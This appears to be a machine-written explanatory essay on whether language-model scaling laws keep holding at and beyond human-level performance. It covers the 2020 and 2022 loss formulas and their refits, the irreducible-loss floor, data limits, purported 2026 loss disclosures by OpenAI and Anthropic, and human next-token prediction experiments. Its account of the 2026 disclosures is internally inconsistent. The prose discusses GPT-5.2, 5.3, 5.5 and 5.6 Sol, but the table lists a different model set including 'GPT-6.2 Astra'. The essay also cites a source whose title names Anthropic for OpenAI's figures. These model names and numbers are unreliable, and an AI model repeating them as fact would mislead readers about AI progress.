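# Do AI scaling laws hold at and beyond human-level capability?

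## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will do at its training task from the model's size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by fitting a curve to the results of many smaller models, then extend the curve to larger ones. The best-known scaling laws are for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are first trained to predict text. Since 2020 developers have used these laws to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Forecasters have also used them to estimate when AI will match or pass skilled people and what would follow, which is harder.

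Scaling laws concern a model's error at predicting text. They are narrower and more exact than the popular sense of "scaling", which *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes is now often taken to mean simply that a bigger model with more compute will be better. Using the laws to forecast progress in science or the economy requires further argument.

### What the loss measures

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a working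 program. Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining and does not depend on the RL stage, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, points out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A token adds nothing if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and its unit is the nat.

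*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives 50% to "really", 80% to "like" and 16% to "chocolate" (these numbers are invented). The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.83, which average 0.92. Undoing the logarithm gives e^−0.92, or about 40%, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities.

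In November 2026, OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4, its 2023 model, and about 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to produce major results in mathematics. By the same conversion, the typical probability for the right token was about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the newer model. Seven points seems small given the capability gap between the two models, though some of that gap comes from later training that the loss does not reflect. OpenAI measured both losses on its internal codebase, so they are not comparable with losses on other text or with a different way of splitting text into tokens.

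### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Transformers are the network design behind almost all current language models. Loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute when the other resources were not the bottleneck, meaning that each doubling of a given resource cut the loss by a constant percentage. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width hardly affected the loss.

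These formulas have no constant term, so they predict that loss falls toward zero as compute grows. No model can predict real text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off. They also found that their laws contradict each other past a certain point, because their recipe adds data so slowly that the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They put this point near 10^24 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training) and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, called the numbers highly uncertain, and conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the unpredictability of language itself.

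Developers also took from this work the rule that ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training updates shrink over a run. The 2020 team had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller.

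They then tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it across a large range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

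The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes this fit, so the arithmetic below illustrates the published law and should not pass for settled fact. Compute enters through the approximation C ≈ 6ND: each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the updates.

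The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token, for Chinchilla. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training data.

### The part that scaling can remove

The constant E is the irreducible loss, which remains however far a developer scales. The rest is the reducible loss. In the usual interpretation, from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The reducible loss estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that the true entropy and the true divergence add up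 exactly to the loss. If a task requires a loss below the irreducible loss, no amount of scaling will achieve it.

Nobody has measured the floor for language directly. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate in 2020, even from the largest models of the time. The 2022 figure of 1.69 is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and its closeness to the earlier 1.7 is weak confirmation because the two teams used different text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a unit that does not depend on how text is split into tokens) for its test setting. The best open model it used as a reference reached 0.638, which would make only about 7% of that model's loss reducible. A modest error in the extrapolated floor would change that share a lot, and OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its own data.

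If the developer divides compute optimally between N and D, reducible loss falls as roughly C^−0.15, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. This exponent comes from minimizing the formula under C ≈ 6ND, which makes N grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Both reducible terms then fall with the same exponent, αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model had a reducible loss of about 0.25. Halving that loss to about 0.12 would take roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Total loss would drop from 1.94 to 1.81, and the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from about 14% to 16%. Halving the reducible loss again would increase the required compute by another factor of 90.

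The 2020 exponent of 0.050, from Kaplan and colleagues, applies to the whole loss, while the 2022 exponent of 0.154 applies only to the part above the floor, so the two can't be compared directly. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites both laws as functions of compute. At 10^21 FLOP they give nearly the same loss, about 2.35 and 2.34 nats. Extended to 10^30 FLOP, the 2020 form gives about 0.83 and the 2022 form about 1.72. Two formulas can therefore fit past models about equally well and still predict very different losses for distant ones, which is reason enough to distrust any long extrapolation based on one functional form.

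A model's abilities can still improve considerably when there is little loss left to remove. Henighan and colleagues trained image models and then adapted them to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. Language models may behave differently, but this result makes a flattening loss curve weak evidence that a model has little left to learn.

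### Three separate questions

Arguments about scaling often run together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does loss keep falling with compute as the fitted formula predicts?
- Does falling loss bring new abilities at a rate that anyone can predict in advance?
- Does either relation change when models reach human level?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the claim about loss from the claim about abilities. They call the first the weak scaling hypothesis and consider it easy to falsify, because researchers can train a larger model and check whether its loss falls on the predicted curve. Their strong scaling hypothesis holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that nobody can falsify it as it stands, because its proponents do not state which abilities will appear or when.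 This objection is fair against the strong hypothesis, but it has less force against a downstream scaling law, a fitted relation that predicts task scores from compute or loss, because those numerical predictions can be tested.

The scaling researchers limited their claims to what the loss results supported. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth trend in loss to aggregate economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies produced it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used a weather analogy. A seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day, and average performance is easier to predict than a single skill, which can show emergence, a sharp rise from near zero in larger models. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had not been clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. The AI safety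 researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* offers a more hopeful view, that performance on most important general measures will become relatively predictable, at least over short periods. The two views are compatible, because an average over many tasks can follow a trend even if we can only guess when a model will acquire a particular dangerous or valuable skill. Whether the average or the individual skill matters depends on what the forecast is for.

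For forecasting, human level means the performance of a skilled professional on a named task, and superhuman means better than the best people at it. Neither level appears in L(N, D), which predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Its floor, E, is the entropy of the text, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes as strictly a property of the data and not of the model. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, not of a human reader. People wrote most of the text, but writing a sentence is a different task from predicting someone else's. There is also no single human level across tasks, since one model can draft contracts like a professional and fail at laboratory planning.

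The formula gives no reason to expect the loss curve to bend at human level, but it doesn't guarantee that the curve will continue either. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most 16 billion parameters, which were below professional standard at most work, so the fit could not have detected a change that appears only above that standard. The curve could also break for reasons unrelated to human ability, such as a shortage of data or an incorrect functional form.

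Even if loss falls smoothly as models reach and pass human level, ability may not improve smoothly. Progress on a task could speed up near the best human performance, or it could slow because the training text has few examples of anything better. A slowdown on one task would barely affect the loss, which is an average over all text.

### From a compute budget to a forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, sought an upper bound on the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on science and the economy would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. They note that a scaling law yields only a loss, which a forecaster must then interpret. They interpreted it by asking how low the loss must be before an expert judge can no longer readily tell the model's output from a human's.

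Perfect imitation would take infinite compute, because the loss approaches the irreducible loss E but never reaches it. Competence can take less compute than imitation, since a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a human. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the compute needed for imitation as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level work, not as an estimate of it.

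Anyone who starts from a compute budget has to get through the same links, in roughly this order:

1. Predict the loss from compute, and check that recent models still land on the curve.
2. Find the loss at which a model matches human performance, if one value will serve.
3. Translate loss into scores on tasks that people care about.
4. Add the gains from RL and from reasoning at the time of use, which pretraining loss does not show.
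5. Choose a measure that can still rank models above human level, and test whether the trend changes there.
6. Argue from task performance to effects on science and the economy.

Errors grow quickly along this chain because loss falls slowly with compute. With the 2022 constants, setting the required reducible loss 10% too low roughly doubles the compute estimate, and setting it at half its true value multiplies the estimate by 90.

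## Checking that loss still falls as predicted

To predict the loss of a large training run, a developer first trains a series of small models of increasing size. They all use the same network design, mix of training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and rule for setting the learning rate at each size. The developer tests every model on the same text, held out from training, and fits the constants in the scaling-law formula to the measured losses. A careful developer leaves the largest of these models out of the fit and checks whether the formula predicts their losses. The developer then uses the formula to calculate the loss for the planned run's compute budget.

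OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to the model's technical report of March 2023, the team fitted a power law in compute plus a constant, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results, and the model's final loss on a held-out part of OpenAI's codebase was very close to the prediction. Published tests probably overstate how often such forecasts succeed, though, because labs have little reason to publicize the ones that miss.

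### How an extrapolation fails

Sometimes the fitting itself goes wrong, as it seems to have done for the 2022 formula. In their 2024 replication attempt, Besiroglu and colleagues read about 240 data points off a figure in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted the same formula to them and got different constants:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
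| Refit of 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2085.4 | 0.37 |

The published confidence intervals were suspiciously narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The published constants also don't match Chinchilla itself. For Chinchilla's compute, they imply an optimum of roughly 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, while the refit implies about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the model the team built. One of the original authors later traced the error to the fitting code, which stopped searching too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them.

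The two sets of constants give Chinchilla almost the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97 nats per token, but their predictions diverge at larger compute budgets. On the refit, reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with 90 times on the published constants. The refit also has a higher floor, 1.82. At 10^26 FLOP the published formula predicts a loss of 1.80, which the refit implies no budget could reach. Both sets of constants come from the same training runs and the same functional form, and a forecaster who used the published constants between 2022 and 2024 could not have seen this disagreement from the formula.

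A correct fit can still fail if the slope changes beyond the last data point. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2022, the broken power law. With a single break it is

L(C) = E + b·C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where d is the compute at which the slope changes and f controls how gradual the change is. Far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If f is 0.2, a run at one tenth of d differs from the unbroken law by less than one part in 100,000, which is much less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. Small runs therefore carry almost no information about a sharp break ahead of them. A gradual break leaves traces earlier, but a plain power law with a slightly different floor will usually fit those traces about as well.

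The formulas also assume that every training token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in 2023 and found that the value of a token decays each time the model sees it again. In their fit, U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass are worth

U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15

fresh tokens. Four passes over a text are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, so modest repetition costs little. Forty passes are worth about 15, and no number of passes is worth much more than 16.

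How soon developers run out of text depends on how many tokens they use per parameter. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over all of it would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla recommends, to save on running costs. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the stock would run out at around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers now add synthetic text written by other models, and how far that extends the supply is one of the larger unknowns in any forecast of loss.

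### The stall of 2023 to 2025

By late 2024, many people in the field thought that scaling up pretraining had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a December talk, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception.

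Outsiders could not check any of this, because the labs kept their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models (models after pretraining and before RL), starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase. OpenAI's post rounds the two oldest figures, so the more precise values used here come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

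| Model | Year | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4, still had a loss close to GPT-4's. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. The reports of a stall were therefore right about the models OpenAI was releasing, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI built its next reasoning model, o3, on a model with a higher loss than GPT-4.5's.

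The flat stretch is weak evidence against the scaling law. The law relates loss to compute, so it predicts no improvement when nobody trains a much larger model. In those years OpenAI put most of its effort into models that were cheaper to run and into RL, which produces gains that base-model loss does not measure.

### The acceleration of 2026

METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, analyzed the curve two days after it appeared. Its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. METR's range for this ratio across different ways of fitting the trend is roughly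 four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A breakpoint fitted to so few models is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI attributes the steepening mostly to research and compute investments that took years to produce results, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

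*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong reply to METR, gives a similar explanation based on public information. gw recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's breakpoint falls. gw also treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once OpenAI fixed the problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing capacity that had outgrown its training runs. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, and the largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for one or more further increases in size. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks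 METR should have included it.

The early part of OpenAI's own curve supports this reading, in which the stall needs more explanation than the recovery. GPT-4 came out a year after the first GPT-3.5 models and four months after ChatGPT, with a loss about 0.08 lower. That is a fall of 0.08 a year measured from GPT-3.5, or 0.24 a year measured from ChatGPT, which is the same order of magnitude as in 2026. A single line from 2022 to early 2026 averages that drop with the long flat stretch after it.

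If OpenAI was working through a backlog of old ideas and spare compute, its loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as those run out. If AI research on pretraining is driving the fall, the pace should hold or increase. The data points published so far fit both explanations.

Another puzzle is that broad measures of ability did not bend when the loss did. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long written reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better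 use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and from lower loss in 2026, the overall trend in scores could look smooth. This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan answered OpenAI's disclosure with Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
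| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic tests on different text, so only the shapes of the two curves are worth comparing. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November 2026, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. About half of that recent fall comes from models Anthropic has not released. Unreleased models appear on the chart months before customers would see them, so adding them to a line of released models makes the end of the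 line steeper.

METR reached a similar judgment in an update to its November post. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, so much that a training run's total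 compute is much less informative about a model than its loss. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

### Why a curve against date does not test the law

A scaling law relates loss to compute for a fixed recipe, and both labs plotted loss against time while they changed the recipe with almost every model. A rough way to write what such a plot shows is

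L(t) = E + k·(g(t)·C(t))^(−γ)

where C(t) is the compute of the run at time t and g(t) is the efficiency of the recipe, meaning how many times more compute the original recipe would need for the same result. The product g·C is the effective compute. If g triples and C stays the same, loss falls exactly as if compute had tripled. Given only the curve of L against t, nobody can recover g, C and γ separately. A fast fall is compatible with a law that has weakened, if efficiency grew quickly enough to hide it, and a slow fall is compatible with a law in perfect health.

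Patel and Han tried to measure the two main parts of g at small scale, using public materials. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), and a public text collection. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole web and use trained classifiers to pick the text that improves models most. They then trained models using combinations of recipes and collections from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

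They could not compare the results by loss, because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, and they were varying the training data. Instead they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the better data had the same effect on scores as using 12.0 times the compute, and the better model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of gain hardly interacted, since adding them up explained 88% of the variation in scores.

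Multiplying the factors together suggests that progress from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using about 44 times the compute. Under the published 2022 exponent, that would remove about 44% of the reducible loss with no additional compute. This is only an illustration, because the factors come from benchmark scores rather than loss, but it shows how much of a fall in loss can come from something other than scale.

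There are good reasons to doubt that the 12.0 and the 3.7 apply to frontier models. A run of 10^19 FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10^26. Small models have little capacity to waste, so filtering helps them a lot. A large model can tolerate mediocre text, and may do worse if its developer filters hard and then has to repeat the remaining data dozens of times. Patel and Han also argue that their measure underestimates the value of work on model design. Much of that work lets developers train at scales where older designs would have become unstable or run out of memory, and a small-scale test does not capture that benefit. They did not examine synthetic data.

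The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test on OpenAI's curve. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. With the published 2022 exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. A later model reached a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's test set, so the irreducible loss must be below that. GPT-4 therefore had at least 0.18 of reducible loss, and the step should have removed at least 0.053, but it removed about 0.034. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 fell somewhat short of the law, and the shortfall would be larger after accounting for two years of better methods. This fits the disappointment people reported at the time. However, the exponent comes from different text, and a change of tokenizer between the two models may have hidden part of the gain.

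A lab could easily produce better evidence by publishing the training compute beside each loss, or by using one of its old recipes to train a model at a new scale. A series of small runs of increasing size from each generation would separate the effect of efficiency gains from the effect of more compute, and the labs almost certainly have such runs already.

### Doubts about the measurements

The change of tokenizer is the most concrete worry. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to one with about twice the vocabulary from GPT-4o on. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token, and the improvement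 over GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. It is not clear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

If it did not, the true curve fell faster in 2023 and 2024 than the published one, and METR's ratio is too high. The switch cannot explain the drop in 2026, however, which came well after it. Measuring in bits per byte would remove the problem for every lab:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

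Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, has raised the concern that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Random error from a small sample matters less when comparing models, because every model is tested on the same tokens. A hard sample raises the loss of every model, so the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. Chance is also unlikely to make loss fall steadily across many successive models.

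A bias that grows over time would be more serious. Newer models may have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, and would then predict the test set better without being better at much else. OpenAI concedes a version of this point for its oldest models, saying that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. It recommends also looking at general text, but used its own codebase for the published plot because it relies on that measure most.

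Two later disclosures together make it likely that base models did improve quickly in 2026, at least at predicting code, so the drop in loss is probably not just an artifact. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out set with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. That is lower than GPT-4.5's 0.876, the best of OpenAI's figures through 2025, and Microsoft presumably did not train its model on OpenAI's internal code. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different data. Neither result shows that the acceleration was sevenfold.

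### The unknown floor

How impressive the fall is depends on how far the loss was above its floor, which is unknown for OpenAI's test data. The table below shows the increase in effective compute that the fall from GPT-4.5 (0.876) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) would imply under the published 2022 exponent, for three invented floors.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4.5 | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Implied growth in effective compute |
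|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.461 | about 4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.376 | 0.261 | about 11 times |
| 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.111 | about 100 times |

The same two measurements are compatible with either a modest advance or an enormous one. All three floors are below the lowest loss OpenAI has reported, so the data doesn't rule out any of them.

Near the floor, a plot of loss against date would flatten even if effective compute kept growing at a constant rate, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of a shrinking gap between the loss and the floor. OpenAI expects this slowdown, and also expects each small gain to correspond to a larger increase in intelligence, though it gives no measurements for the second claim. But a plot flattens in the same way when a lab stops scaling or runs out of ideas. OpenAI's loss stayed at about 0.90 from 2023 to 2025, then fell to 0.73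 a year later. Before that drop, the curve could easily have been mistaken for one near its floor.

Training a series of models with the same recipe and increasing compute would distinguish these cases. On logarithmic axes, the curve of total loss against compute flattens as loss nears its floor, and subtracting the right constant from the loss makes the curve straight. But that constant depends partly on the recipe. For example, a model trained mostly on web pages and tested on code levels off at a loss above the code's true entropy, and better training data can lower that loss.

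OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing loss from 0.732 to 0.70 would take less than 2 times the effective compute if the loss floor is 0.30, and about 25 times if it is 0.65.

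## Finding where human performance lies on the loss scale

Even a forecaster who trusts the loss curve must decide which loss corresponds to human performance. Researchers have tried to locate it in three ways. Some have measured how well people predict text, which puts human level at a loss that small models had reached by 2019. Others have equated human level with the irreducible loss, which no finite model reaches. Others have asked how low the loss must fall before an expert can no longer tell a model's writing from a person's. This gives a loss between the other two, but its value depends heavily on two numbers nobody has measured.

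### How well people predict text

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a human guesser to find out how predictable English is. He showed the subject the beginning of a passage and asked for the next letter. The subject kept guessing until the answer was right, then went on to the next letter. Each guess was one of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only eight times.

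The list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage, because an identical twin of the subject could reconstruct the passage from the counts alone. Shannon could therefore use the counts to bound the entropy of the text. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter lies between

Σ i·(q_i − q_{i+1})·log₂ i and −Σ q_i·log₂ q_i

When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Only the upper bound describes the subject's performance. It is the loss of someone who ranks the letters as the subject did and assigns a fixed probability to each rank. The lower bound estimates how predictable the text could be to a perfect reader.

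Guess counts do not record how sure the subject was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, fixed this by having subjects bet on each symbol at odds of 27 for 1. Suppose a subject divides all the available capital among the 27 symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the symbol that comes up had probability p, the capital grows by a factor of 27p. The capital S_n after n bets, starting from 1, then gives the subject's loss:

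loss = (1 − (1/n)·log₂₇ S_n)·log₂ 27 bits per symbol

A subject who knows nothing bets evenly, never gains or loses, and scores 4.75 bits, while one who scores 1.3 bits multiplies their capital about elevenfold with every letter.

*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeated Shannon's test, whose only subject was reportedly his wife, with 683 people recruited online, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The lowest upper bound measured was about 1.41 bits per character, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. Earlier small studies had found anything from about 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the person and the book. The paper also reports that twelve people who bet on a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson scored between 1.29 and 1.90. By 2019 the best language model had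 already reached 1.08 on its own test text.

These figures roughly place human performance on the loss scale. If a token averages 4.5 characters, 1.22 bits per character is about 3.8 nats per token, roughly twice Chinchilla's 1.94. The texts differ, and the human estimate uses a 27-symbol alphabet without capitals or punctuation, so I would conclude only that the human loss is higher.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same text. Sixty people, from the staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research and from a Facebook group, guessed the most likely next token in random passages of OpenWebText. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven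 people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Accuracy is not loss, however, and nobody can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment with 54 people, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons. A participant saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next one. One was the true token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The participant then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, such comparisons are enough to recover h(y), the probability a person gives to the true token y:

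h(y) = 1 / Σ_x [h(x)/h(y)]

The researchers estimated this sum from a small sample of candidates x, weighted to correct for how often GPT-2 small produces each one. People performed worse than GPT-2 small.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers found that a small sample could understate a predictor's loss by up to half a bit, which would make the human players look better than they are. However, the method heavily penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand, which could make them look worse. In the guessing experiment, counting only tokens that are whole words narrowed the gap considerably. But people also did worse in a separate study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, where 50 people combined had 28% accuracy on a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

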